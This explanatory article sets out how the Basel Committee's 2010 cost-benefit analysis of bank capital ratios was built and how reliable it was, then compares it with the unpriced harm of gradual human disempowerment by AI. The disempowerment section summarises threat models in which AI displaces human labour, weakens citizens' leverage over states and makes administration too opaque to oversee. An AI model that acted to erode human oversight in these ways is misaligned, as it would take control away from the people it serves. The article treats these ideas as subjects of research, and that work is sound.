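# Cost-benefit analysis of bank capital rules and of harms from human disempowerment

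## What are bank capital rules, and what is human disempowerment?

Bank capital rules set the minimum funding that a bank must raise from its owners, whose money absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Human disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, their governments or the systems that act for them, and some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could cause it gradually. A capital rule imposes a cost every year to reduce the risk of a rare but severe banking crisis. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators justified that cost by estimating how much such a crisis would cost the economy. A rule that kept people in charge of decisions AI could make faster or more cheaply would also impose a cost every year, but the loss it guards against has no market price.

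### Bank capital

A bank mostly lends out other people's money. Suppose it has assets of 100, nearly all loans, funded by 95 from depositors and other lenders and 5 from its shareholders. The 5 is its capital. If borrowers then fail to repay 6, the loss is more than the bank's capital can cover.

| | Before the loss | After a loss of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 94 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | 95 | 95 |
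| Capital | 5 | −1 |

The shareholders' stake is gone and the bank owes more than it owns, so it is insolvent. If it had started with capital of 8 and debts of 92, the same loss would have left it with capital of 2, and it could have kept operating.

*Bank capital and liquidity* (Farag, Harland and Nixon, 2013), a Bank of England primer, gives the example of a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. The bank can recover that average loss by charging a little over 5% interest. Capital is meant to absorb the larger losses in years when far more borrowers default than the bank expected, often at the same time.

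The same primer warns against saying that banks "hold" capital or set it aside, because capital is a source of funding and the bank has lent the money out along with the rest. (The Bank of England's public explainer, *What is capital?*, does use the phrase "set aside".) A bank with more capital can therefore lend as much as before, whereas if capital were idle cash, each extra unit would be a unit not lent. A capital rule has a cost because shareholders take losses first and generally expect a higher return than the bank's lenders do, and the bank may pass the difference on to its borrowers.

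Regulators usually state the requirement as a capital ratio, which is capital divided by risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its riskiness, then adding the results. Banking Dive, a trade publication, lists some American weights: 0% for US government bonds, 100% for second mortgages and 150% for unsecured loans 90 days overdue. If the bank above had 40 in government bonds, 50 in second mortgages and 10 in overdue loans, its risk-weighted assets would be 0 + 50 + 15 = 65 and its capital ratio 5/65, or 7.7%. Moving 20 from mortgages to bonds would cut its risk-weighted assets to 45 and raise the ratio to 11.1%, even if the bank issued no new shares. The leverage ratio, a cruder measure, divides capital by total assets without weighting them, so it would be 5% both before and after the move.

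The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of ten leading economies founded it at the end of 1974, after the West German bank Herstatt failed. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. In 1988 it agreed a minimum capital ratio of 8%. Banks nevertheless entered the crisis of 2007–09 with too much debt for their capital and too few assets they could quickly turn into cash, and at the height of the crisis many people stopped believing the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported. The British government had to rescue several banks, and the Bank of England describes the recession that followed as the country's deepest for 80 years, with a million more people out of work. In December 2010 the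 Committee issued Basel III, which required more capital and more of it in ordinary shares and retained profits. It also added a minimum leverage ratio as a check on the risk weights. *Assessment of the macroeconomic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (Bank for International Settlements, 2010) summarised the economic case, which weighed the output saved by having fewer crises against the output lost because loans became more expensive.

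### Cost-benefit analysis

That case was a cost-benefit analysis, which compares all the gains and losses from a rule in one unit, usually money. *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sunstein, 2021) gives a stylised example. A clean-air rule costs $900 million a year. It prevents 100 deaths, which the regulator values at $10 million each, and illnesses valued at another $350 million. The benefits total $1.35 billion, which is $450 million more than the cost, so on these figures the rule is worth having.

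Economists derive figures like the $10 million from willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A known weakness of the method is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Sunstein observes that a very rich person might offer $2,000 for something that hardly improves their life, while a very poor person might offer only $20 for something that improves theirs a great deal.

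Costs and benefits also fall at different times, and analysts reduce later ones by a fixed percentage a year. This is called discounting, and the usual reason for it is that people prefer benefits sooner and costs later. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising spending and regulation, sets the rate at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, so £1,000 of benefit five years away counts as £1,000 / 1.035⁵, or £842. The rate then falls to 3%, and to 2.5% from year 76, so £1,000 a century away counts as about £51. The rate for effects on life and health is lower, at 1.5%, and would make the same £1,000 count as about £226. How an analyst classifies a distant harm can therefore change its weight more than fourfold, even if the estimated size of the harm stays the same. These are the rates of February 2026; HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) re-examined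 them.

Bank regulators could conveniently measure costs and benefits in output, the value of what an economy produces in a year. Banking crises and economy-wide changes in the price of credit are big enough to affect output noticeably. Most regulators can't use this measure. For example, officials who follow the UK government's manual may not count changes in GDP when they compare options, because few proposals are big enough to have a noticeable effect on it.

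Cost-benefit analysis can help regulators decide how strict a rule should be, as well as whether to adopt it. The American executive order of 1993 on regulation, quoted by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), requires agencies to choose the approaches that "maximize net benefits". For a capital ratio *k* with benefits *B(k)* and costs *C(k)*, this means maximizing *B(k) − C(k)*. The maximum is usually where the marginal benefit, the gain from one more step, equals the marginal cost. Suppose that raising the ratio from 8% to 9% prevents losses worth 10 a year, and that the next three points prevent losses worth 6, 3 and 1, because each layer of capital protects against a rarer disaster than the last. If every point costs 3, the regulator should stop at 11%, where the benefit of the last point equals its cost, because going to 12% would lose 2.

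The same order requires agencies to consider effects that are difficult to quantify. A benefit that is described but not quantified can still count in favour of a rule, but agencies have no marginal value to compare with the marginal cost, so they can't use the analysis to choose a capital requirement of 11% over 10% or 14%.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could threaten humanity slowly, without a rebellion by machines or a plot by people. Most other accounts of the threat involve a sudden seizure of control. The paper starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without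 human labour and thought. Firms need workers, and cultures need people to make things and pass them on. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can withhold their effort or refuse an order.

AI that did this work as well and more cheaply would remove the need for people to do it. Firms and governments that kept people involved would fall behind those that did not, so each would have a reason to replace people even if all regretted the result. The deliberate controls would weaken too, because most people's spending depends on wages, and much of the force of their votes comes from the state's dependence on its citizens. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. The systems also affect one another. For example, companies that no longer depended on human workers could use their wealth to shape the laws. Kulveit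 and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to them.

Economic output could keep growing throughout disempowerment. This is the most awkward part of the thesis for the comparison with banking, because a banking crisis shows up in GDP, while disempowerment might coincide with a boom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a classification of ways in which AI could end human civilisation or human control of it, likewise includes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it. It also notes that formal authority could survive after effective influence had gone; parliaments, for example, might go on passing laws.

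*Position* (2025) argues for the thesis from incentives and historical comparison. It was presented at a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for defending a view. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the thesis leaves out society's capacity to react. According to Jedlička, every feedback in the gradual scenarios makes matters worse and people drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas the history of technology is full of movements, conflicts and reversals. The criticism is fair, but it concerns how likely disempowerment is, not how bad it would be. A cost-benefit analysis needs both, and neither side provides a probability that an analyst could multiply by a loss.

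"Disempowerment" also covers several losses that need not occur together. Agency is a person's ability to make choices that are their own and that affect what happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found people who asked it to script personal messages and apparently sent them word for word. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their messages had an effect, but the senders had not chosen the words, or perhaps even the purpose. Sharma and colleagues call this situational disempowerment. It can be temporary, since someone who regrets a message can write the next one unaided, and they distinguish it from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

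Democratic responsiveness is the degree to which government decisions follow what citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the rentier state, which is funded mainly by oil or similar income. Such a state has little need of its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to give them a say. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies might end up in the same position, even while it still held elections.

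Oversight is the ability of people to see, question and reverse what an AI system or institution does. People would lose it if a state handed its administration to AI systems too opaque for anyone to follow, another of the cases that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Such a system might refuse a family a housing benefit, and no official could explain the refusal or overturn it. The decision might still be right and follow rules that most voters support, so oversight can be lost without any loss of responsiveness. The citizens of an oil state, by contrast, may understand what their government is doing but be unable to change it.

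### What "no price" means

To call these losses unpriced can mean three different things, and each calls for a different response.

Saying that a harm lacks a price may mean that nobody has measured it, which research could change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand, and does not measure it in any actual society. Kulveit and colleagues also treat the measurement of human influence as an unsolved problem.

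Researchers may instead have measured the harm without putting a monetary value on it. Sharma and colleagues report that even the most common severe pattern they looked for, the potential to badly distort a user's beliefs about reality, occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. This figure measures only the potential for harm, and there is no rate for converting it into pounds or dollars. Inferring one from people's choices would be difficult, because users gave conversations with more disempowering potential higher approval than average.

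The remaining possibility is that money is the wrong measure. Sunstein broadly favours cost-benefit analysis, but he accepts that people value a hammer and a friendship in different ways, not just by different amounts, and that a single scale may lose this difference. A better survey will not persuade someone who believes that a vote or a right of appeal is not the kind of thing that can have a price, and the arguments for that belief are ethical.

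Official categories can blur the distinction between effects that cannot be expressed in money for lack of a method and those that cannot be as a matter of principle. The UK government sorts effects into "monetisable" and "unmonetisable". The second group includes effects that officials can count, such as the number of species a project harms, and effects they can only describe. The government gives national security as an example of an effect that generally cannot be expressed in money. An impact assessment that labelled the loss of democratic control "unmonetisable" would not show whether the reason was a missing method or a principle.

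## How was the case for higher bank capital calculated?

The Basel Committee published the calculation in August 2010 in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity*. A working group drawn from central banks, supervisors and international institutions compared two versions of an economy, one in which banks kept the capital they had on average before the reforms and one in which they had finished building up more. For each capital ratio, the group weighed the output saved in an average year against the output lost.

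The calculation used a capital ratio that counted only tangible common equity, which is ordinary shares and retained profits minus intangible assets such as goodwill. It started from the ratio's historical average of about 7%.

### The formula

The net benefit of moving from 7% to a higher ratio *k* is

*N(k) = [p(7) − p(k)] × L − c × (k − 7)*

Here *p(k)* is the probability that a banking crisis starts in a given year, *L* is the cost of a crisis as a percentage of a year's output, and *c* is the percentage of output lost each year for each extra point of capital. If more capital cut the annual probability from 5% to 4%, and a crisis cost 60% of a year's output, the benefit would be 0.01 × 60, or 0.6% of output a year.

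A crisis may depress output for many years, while the rule has a cost every year. To make the two comparable, the formula adds up all the later losses from a crisis and assigns the total to the year the crisis begins. The Basel Committee compares this to a museum that pays for guards and maintenance every year and in return has a lower chance each year of a break-in that could permanently destroy works of art.

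### How often crises happen and what they cost

The working group estimated how often crises occur from two historical lists covering the Committee's member countries from 1985 to 2009. Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) counted 34 crises, while Laeven and Valencia (2008), who classified crises differently, counted 24. Dividing each count by the number of countries times the number of years gives a frequency of 5.2% or 3.6% a year. The average across definitions and groups of countries is about 4.5%, or roughly one crisis every 20 to 25 years in any given country. The formula needs only the change in probability, so this figure serves mainly as a check on the models described below, which give an average probability of 4.6% at a capital ratio of 7%.

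The cost of a crisis depends heavily on how the economy recovers. Output first falls below the path it had been following. If it later catches up with that path, the loss is the sum of the yearly gaps until it does. If it instead resumes its old growth rate from a lower level, the gap continues every year indefinitely.

The working group took 13 comparable estimates of this loss from earlier research. Four of them, which assume that the damage eventually ends, range from 16% to 21% of a year's output, with a median of 19%. The other nine allow for permanent damage and range from 42% to 302%, with a median of 158%. The median of all 13 is 63%. The group left out studies that measured only the fall from peak to trough, typically 9% or 10%, because that measure leaves out how long the economy takes to recover.

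A loss that continues for ever has a finite total only if later years count for less. Where studies reported a permanent drop in output, the Basel Committee converted it into a single sum with a discount rate of 5% a year. A permanent drop of *δ* then costs

*δ / (1 − 1/1.05) = 21δ*

so a drop of 7.5% costs about 158% of a year's output and a drop of 3% costs 63%. The rate matters a good deal. At 2.5% the median of all the estimates would rise from 63% to 82%, and at 10% it would fall to 50%.

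The central estimate, 63%, comes from the more cautious of two methods in a single paper, by Boyd, Kwak and Smith (2005). It falls between a cluster of low estimates and a wider spread of high ones, and the nearest estimates on either side are 42% and 95%. The 63% figure is best read as a compromise between two views about whether economies recover from banking crises.

The working group gave the 158% figure less weight than the other two. The longer output stays low, the more likely it is that something else is the cause, such as a slowdown in productivity that would have happened anyway. A recession may also cause a banking crisis, in which case the crisis did not cause all the lost output. Hoggarth, Reis and Saporta (2002) tested for this by comparing countries that had crises with similar countries that did not, and their estimate fell only from 16% to 13%.

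### How capital changes the probability of a crisis

To find *p(k)*, the working group used three families of models.

Reduced-form models estimate the statistical relationship between banks' capital and later crises. Researchers at the UK's Financial Services Authority and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, for example, used data on 14 rich countries from 1980 to 2008. They related the chance of a crisis to banks' capital and liquid assets, house prices, and the balance of trade and other payments with the rest of the world. In their model, raising the ratio of capital to total assets by one percentage point cuts the odds of a crisis by a little under 30%. The Bank of Japan supplied two more models of this kind.

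Portfolio models treat the banking system like an investor's collection of risky bonds. In these models, a bank fails when losses on its assets use up all or nearly all of its capital. Several banks may fail at once because their assets tend to lose value together. The Bank of England's model covered the five largest British banks and defined a crisis as the failure of at least two. It used movements in the banks' share prices to estimate how much the value of their assets fluctuates. Two other models covered the 51 largest banks in the world and defined a crisis as four or more failures.

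The third family contained one model, a stress test by the Bank of Canada. It simulated a very severe recession and traced how losses would spread among six Canadian banks through loans between them and through forced asset sales that push down prices for everyone. The Basel Committee reported the results but left them out of its average because they give the probability of bank failures once a severe shock has happened. The average therefore uses six models.

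| Annual probability of a crisis (%) | Ratio of 7% | Ratio of 10% | Ratio of 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Services Authority and National Institute | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Bank of Japan, linear | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Bank of Japan, non-linear | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Portfolio model with estimated default rates | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Bank of England | 6.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Bank for International Settlements | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
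| Average | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

In all six models, more capital reduces the risk, and each extra point generally reduces it by less than the one before. How quickly the risk falls varies between models, and at a ratio of 10% the highest estimate is nine times the lowest. Nearly all the models used the ratio of capital to total assets, so the working group had to convert their results to risk-weighted ratios using data on American and euro-area banks, which added another source of error.

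### What an extra point of capital costs

The working group estimated the cost in two steps, starting with the effect on loan rates. It used the accounts of 6,660 banks from 1993 to 2007 to construct a typical bank for each of 13 countries, then replaced some of each typical bank's long-term debt with capital. This made funding more expensive, because shareholders had earned an average return of 14.8% a year, far more than the banks' lenders received. The group assumed that each bank would raise its loan rates just enough to keep shareholders' returns the same. The median increase for each extra percentage point of capital was 13 basis points (0.13 percentage points), or £130 a year on a £100,000 business loan.

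The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), the companion study of transition costs, uses a simpler example to show where a figure of this size comes from. A bank has assets of 100, all with a risk weight of 100%, and two thirds of them are loans. It pays 5% on its debt and 15% on its capital. If it replaces 1 of debt with 1 of capital, its funding costs rise by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 a year. To recover that from loans of 66.7, it must raise its lending rates by 0.10/66.7, or 15 basis points.

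The second step was to estimate how more expensive loans affect output. The Basel Committee used 13 models of whole economies. Some already included bank capital, and the committee entered the 13-basis-point rise in loan rates into those that did not. When credit costs more, firms and households borrow and invest less. The economy then has fewer machines and buildings and produces less, though it keeps growing at the same rate. The median loss was 0.09% of output a year for each extra percentage point of capital, and the estimates ranged from 0.02% to 0.35%.

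### The worked example

With these inputs, a regulator can assess each one-point increase in capital separately. An increase is worthwhile if the fall in the probability of a crisis, multiplied by the cost of a crisis, exceeds 0.09% of output. The probabilities below are averages of the six models, with banks' liquid assets unchanged. The last three columns give the benefit of each increase as a percentage of annual output.

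| Step | Probability of a crisis (%) | Fall (points) | Crisis costs 19% | Crisis costs 63% | Crisis costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | 4.6 to 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 2.53 |
| 8% to 9% | 3.0 to 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 1.74 |
| 9% to 10% | 1.9 to 1.4 | 0.5 | **0.10** | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 10% to 11% | 1.4 to 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 11% to 12% | 1.0 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
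| 12% to 13% | 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | **0.13** | 0.32 |
| 13% to 14% | 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 14% to 15% | 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.16** |

The figures in bold mark the last increase in the capital ratio whose benefit exceeds its cost. If crises do no permanent damage and cost 19% of a year's output, the regulator should stop at a ratio of 10%, because the next percentage point would add a benefit of 0.08% and a cost of 0.09%. If crises cost 63%, the middle estimate, the regulator should stop at 13%. If they cost 158%, the benefit exceeds the cost for every increase in the table, so the best ratio is 15% or higher.

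In the middle case, raising the capital ratio from 7% to 13% lowers the annual probability of a crisis by 4.1 percentage points, which is worth 4.1 × 0.63 = 2.58% of output. The six extra points of capital cost 6 × 0.09 = 0.54% of output, leaving a total net benefit of 2.04% a year. The Basel Committee gives 1.96%, probably because it used unrounded probabilities. Its totals peak at the same capital ratios as those in the table.

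| Net benefit (% of annual output), as published | Crisis costs 19% | Crisis costs 63% | Crisis costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 10% | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| Ratio of 13% | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| Ratio of 15% | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

All nine figures are positive. This result is stronger than any of the three stopping points because it holds whether or not crises leave permanent damage. The table also shows that setting the ratio too high loses less output than setting it too low. A regulator who chose 13% when crises cost only 19% would give up 0.12% of output a year compared with the best choice. One who chose 10% would give up 0.25% if crises cost 63%, and at least 1.2% if they cost 158%.

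The point at which raising capital stops being worthwhile depends heavily on the estimates used. With the middle crisis cost and the Bank of England's probabilities alone, the last worthwhile step ends at about 11%, but with those of the Financial Services Authority and the National Institute, every step up to 15% is worthwhile. If each point of capital cost 0.35% of output, the highest of the 13 estimates, the regulator should stop at 9%.

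The best capital ratio also depends on other rules. The Committee's proposals of December 2009 included a liquidity requirement, which would make banks rely more on stable, long-term funding. The working group estimated that meeting it would cost another 0.08% of output a year and would make crises less likely, so extra capital would prevent fewer of them. With that requirement in place, the best ratio falls from 10% to 9% in the low case but stays at 13% in the middle case.

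### Cautious assumptions

The working group generally chose assumptions that raised the estimated cost of higher capital. The most important was that banks recover the whole cost of extra capital by charging borrowers more (full pass-through). A bank could instead absorb a one-percentage-point increase in its capital ratio by cutting operating expenses by 3.5%, or by letting its return on equity fall by 1.9 percentage points.

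The group also assumed that shareholders would keep demanding the same return from a safer bank. In theory they should accept less, because they bear less risk when the bank has less debt. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, in an idealised market without taxes, the mix of debt and shares does not affect a firm's total cost of funding. If shareholders required a return of 10% instead of 14.8%, an extra point of capital would raise loan rates by only 7 basis points and reduce output by about 0.05%. That would move the stopping point in the table above from 10% to 12% in the low case, and in the middle case the benefits of every step up to 15% would exceed the costs.

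The calculation omits several likely benefits. Higher capital might make crises milder as well as rarer, but the Basel Committee had only ten crises to test this on and found no statistically significant relationship, so it assumed capital had no effect on severity. It also left out the benefit of smaller economic ups and downs in ordinary years. The formula values a crisis at its average cost, although people commonly pay more than the average loss to insure against a disaster. The historical losses come from crises in which governments intervened heavily to protect the economy, and they would probably have been larger without that intervention.

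Some assumptions, however, were not cautious. Many banking crises follow unsustainable booms, and a researcher who projects the boom years forward will overstate how much output was lost in the crisis. Banks might respond to a stricter rule by taking risks that supervisors do not notice, or lending might move to firms outside the rules. Either would make capital less effective than it is in the models. The group pointed out that this would not necessarily justify a lower requirement, since regulators might need to require more capital to reduce risk by the same amount. The cost calculation also used typical banks, which hides differences between real ones. For example, banks that are short of capital may react more strongly than banks with plenty to spare.

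The working group was therefore cautious about the cost of capital but less consistently cautious about the cost of crises. It accordingly drew the modest conclusion that there was "considerable room" to tighten the requirements and still produce a net benefit.

### Why the report named no ideal ratio

The Basel Committee wrote that the 2010 study "should not be viewed as indicating a particular calibration level". It meant the study to show the range of capital ratios over which benefits exceed costs, and it was using other evidence to set the requirement, including a survey of how the proposals would affect individual banks. Some readers still took a target from the study. For example, *EU implementation of the final Basel III* (Copenhagen Economics, 2021) treats 13% as the study's optimal level, although that ratio is best only under the middle estimate of crisis costs.

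The results were also impractical to turn directly into a rule because the assessment used older definitions of capital and risk-weighted assets and counted all the capital that banks had, including any above the legal minimum. Basel III tightened the definitions and set a minimum of 4.5% in common equity plus a buffer of 2.5%, for a total of 7%. This does not measure the same thing as the 7% from which the assessment started, so subtracting it from 13% does not show how far regulators fell short. Under the new definitions, large international banks had an average ratio of only 5.7% at the end of 2009.

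### The cost of the transition

The long-term assessment left out the years when banks would be building up their capital. Banks that have to do this quickly may ration loans as well as charge more for them, and in 2010 most economies were still recovering from the crisis. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group, which brought together economists from 15 countries and several international institutions, estimated these temporary costs but not the benefits.

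The group ran 89 models for its interim report, which appeared on the same day as the long-term assessment. If banks raised their capital ratio by one percentage point over four years, output would fall to a low of 0.19% below its expected path four and a half years after the start, then begin to recover. Models that included tighter lending standards as well as higher loan rates gave a median loss of 0.32%, before any effects from other countries. When the models also included central banks easing monetary policy in response, the loss fell to 0.17%.

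By December regulators had agreed on the 7% requirement and a timetable running to 2019, so the Macroeconomic Assessment Group could estimate the effect of the actual reform. Banks needed to raise capital by 1.3 points, from 5.7% to 7%. If phased in over eight years, each point would lower output by at most 0.17%, so the whole increase would lower it by at most 1.3 × 0.17, or 0.22%. The loss would peak nearly nine years after the start, and until then annual growth would be about 0.03 percentage points slower. These eight-year estimates rest on medians of 97 sets of results, and several individual models gave losses of more than 0.5% for a single point of capital. A faster phase-in would lower output slightly more. Scaled up to 1.3 points, the interim report's estimates imply a maximum loss of 0.25% with a four-year phase-in and 0.29% with a two-year one.

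In the December simulations, output was still 0.10% below its baseline path after 12 years for each point of capital, close to the permanent loss of 0.09% in the long-term assessment. This does not fully support the Bank for International Settlements' statement, made when it published the interim report, that GDP would return to its baseline path in later years.

The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, estimated that a two-point increase and related reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower after five years. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's interim estimate for a two-point increase was 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Different assumptions may explain much of the gap. The industry's economists assumed that, without new rules, banks would return to their pre-crisis levels of borrowing, which made the required change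 larger. They also expected shareholders to demand higher returns as governments withdrew their support for banks, whereas the long-term assessment held those returns constant and treated even that assumption as pessimistic.

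## How reliable were the numbers behind bank capital rules?

In *The costs and benefits of bank capital*, De Bandt, Hancock and other economists from central banks and supervisors (2019) compared the Basel Committee's 2010 assessment with later research. They concluded that the benefits of extra capital still exceeded its costs over a wide range of capital ratios. They thought the best ratio was probably similar to or higher than the one the 2010 figures implied, but estimates of it varied widely across the studies they reviewed.

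### Nine estimates of the best ratio

Eight later studies used essentially the same method as the 2010 assessment. Miles and colleagues (2013) studied Britain, as did Brooke and colleagues (2015) at the Bank of England. Fender and Lewrick (2016), at the Bank for International Settlements, covered the Basel Committee's member countries. Firestone and colleagues (2017) at the Federal Reserve, the Minneapolis Fed (2017), and Barth and Miller (2018) studied the United States. Cline (2017) covered the United States, Japan and western Europe, and Almenberg and colleagues (2017), at Sweden's central bank, studied Sweden.

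In the table, the offset is the share of the extra funding cost that disappears because investors accept lower returns from a safer bank.

| Study | Cost of a crisis (% of annual output) | Discount rate (%) | Offset (%) | Best capital ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 19–158 | 5 | 0 | 10–15 |
| Miles and colleagues | 140 | 2.5 | 45 | 16–20 |
| Brooke and colleagues | 43 | 3.5 | 50 | 10–14 |
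| Fender and Lewrick | 63–100 | 5 | 0 | 10–11 |
| Firestone and colleagues | 41–99 | 2.7 | 50 | 13–25 |
| Cline | 64 | 1.5 | 35–60 | 12–14 |
| Minneapolis Fed | 158 | 5 | 50 | 23.5 |
| Barth and Miller | 47 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Almenberg and colleagues | 180 | 0–3 | 0 | 10–24 |

The last column mixes different measures. Some studies count only common equity, while others use Tier 1 capital, which adds a few instruments such as bonds that a bank can write off when it is in trouble. The 2010 assessment used older definitions, and its results are not straightforward to convert. Firestone and colleagues, using data on American banks, converted its range of 10–15% into 9.3–15.5% of Tier 1 capital. Brooke and colleagues converted its result for moderately lasting crisis damage and got 16–19% for Britain. Some of the gap between 10% and 25% therefore comes from measuring capital differently, and de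 Bandt and colleagues thought the studies published too little information for anyone to correct for this.

The nine estimates are also less independent than they look, so where they agree, they may be repeating a shared input. Fender and Lewrick took their crisis probabilities from the 2010 assessment, as did Cline. The Minneapolis Fed took its crisis cost from the top of the 2010 range. It deliberately relied on the framework that regulators already used, and still arrived at a capital ratio well above any the Basel Committee had tested. Disagreements between the studies rarely come from the formula.

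Other work has not narrowed the range. *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area*, a discussion paper from the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, gives best ratios from 8% in Belgium to 27% in Cyprus, with higher ratios for less resilient economies. The Financial Services Forum's *Too Much of a Good Thing* cites a review by the accounting firm PwC that found a range of 12% to 19.5%. The Forum, which represents the largest American banks, uses this range to argue that they already have enough capital, but campaigners for higher requirements could cite the top of it.

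### What drives the spread

The duration of the damage and the discount rate matter as much in the later studies as they did in 2010. Miles and colleagues assumed that a crisis lowers output by 10% in the first year, by 7.5% in each of the next five, and by 2.5% for ever after. With their discount rate of 2.5%, the loss is

*10 + 7.5 × 4.65 + (2.5 / 0.025) / 1.025⁵ ≈ 10 + 35 + 88 = 133*

or 133% of a year's output, close to the 140% in the table. The 4.65 is the discounted value of 1 a year for five years. Two thirds of the loss comes from the small permanent drop. At the Basel Committee's rate of 5%, the same crisis would cost about 82% of a year's output, and at Cline's rate of 1.5% about 200%. Nobody has to disagree about what happens in a crisis for the estimates to differ by a factor of more than two.

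Evidence since 2010 suggests that financial crises do lasting damage to output. De Bandt and colleagues cite a 2018 International Monetary Fund finding that output losses from the 2008 crisis had persisted for a decade, even in some countries that had no banking crisis. Romer and Romer (2017) estimated that output was 4–5% below its expected path nearly two years after a financial shock, with significant effects for five years or more. Furceri and Mourougane (2012) estimated permanent losses of 1.5% to 2.4%. These findings make the lowest estimate from 2010, 19% of a year's output, hard to defend as a central case. Brooke and colleagues still estimated a fairly low cost, partly because they counted only the damage a financial crisis adds to a recession that would have happened anyway.

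Researchers also disagree about the cost of capital. The Basel Committee assumed no offset, while most studies that estimate one find a figure near 50%, though Barth and Miller find one close to zero. An offset of 50% roughly halves the output lost for each point of capital, which raises the best capital ratio.

Some of the remaining cost is also arguably not a cost to society, because it is tax that banks pay to the government. Banks can deduct interest from their taxable profits, so a bank that replaces debt with shares pays more tax. This extra tax accounts for 25% to 30% of the 2010 estimate of the economic drag. Several later studies left it out.

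Estimates vary most on how much an extra percentage point of capital reduces the annual probability of a crisis, ranging from 0.03 to 1.7 percentage points. Multiplied by a crisis cost of 63% of output, the low estimate gives a benefit of 0.02% of output a year and the high one 1.07%. The 2010 cost of 0.09% lies between them, so whether the extra point is worth having depends on which estimate is used.

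The range exaggerates the disagreement, however, because the studies started from different capital ratios, and an extra point of capital has less effect when banks already have more. Two researchers could agree on the effect at every ratio and still report very different numbers.

Some of the remaining difference comes from method. "Top-down" models relate crises in whole countries to the capital of their banking systems. "Bottom-up" models estimate the losses of individual banks and simulate how often enough of them would fail together. The top-down models that de Bandt and colleagues reviewed control for financial conditions such as credit growth, but apparently not for economic growth. A slowdown can both erode banks' capital and set off a crisis, so a model that omits economic growth may overstate how much capital protects against crises.

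Finally, the studies make different assumptions about how well the other post-2008 reforms will work. The most important of these reforms are resolution regimes, which let authorities wind up or restructure a failing bank without a public rescue. Large banks must also issue debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares when a bank is failing. If these reforms work, crises will be rarer or cheaper and banks will need less capital.

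Brooke and colleagues found that in past crises where governments had acted quickly, output fell by 1–2% in the long run, compared with 4% in an average crisis. They assumed that Britain's new regime would limit its losses to the lower range, which cut the estimated cost of a crisis by more than 60%. Together with other reforms, this lowered their estimate of the best capital ratio by five percentage points. Firestone and colleagues also allowed for the new loss-absorbing debt, but estimated that it would save only 4% of a year's output per crisis and have little effect on the best ratio. No major crisis had tested the reforms, so both groups had to rely heavily on judgement.

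No single input explains the results. Brooke and colleagues put the cost of a crisis at 43% of a year's output and Barth and Miller put it at 47%, yet their results were at least 11 points apart.

### Rarer crises or milder ones

A more basic problem is that the 2010 assessment treated capital as making crises rarer but not milder, and its estimate of the benefits depended mostly on this assumption. Jordà, Richter, Schularick and Taylor (2017) found nearly the opposite in a study of 90 banking crises in 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2013. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a crisis, and rapid growth in lending was a much better warning sign. But countries that entered a crisis with better-capitalised banks had milder recessions.

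The economist John Cochrane objected that capital is not assigned at random. Banks may raise more of it when they or their supervisors see danger coming, which would hide any protective effect. De Bandt and colleagues, working with Schularick, reran the analysis with a control for changes in capital before each crisis, and capital still did not predict crises. In the journal version of the review, more capital goes with slightly more crises in all four versions of the model, though no estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The control addresses part of Cochrane's objection, but it cannot show what would have happened to the same banks with less capital. Other research does find that individual banks with more capital are less likely to fail.

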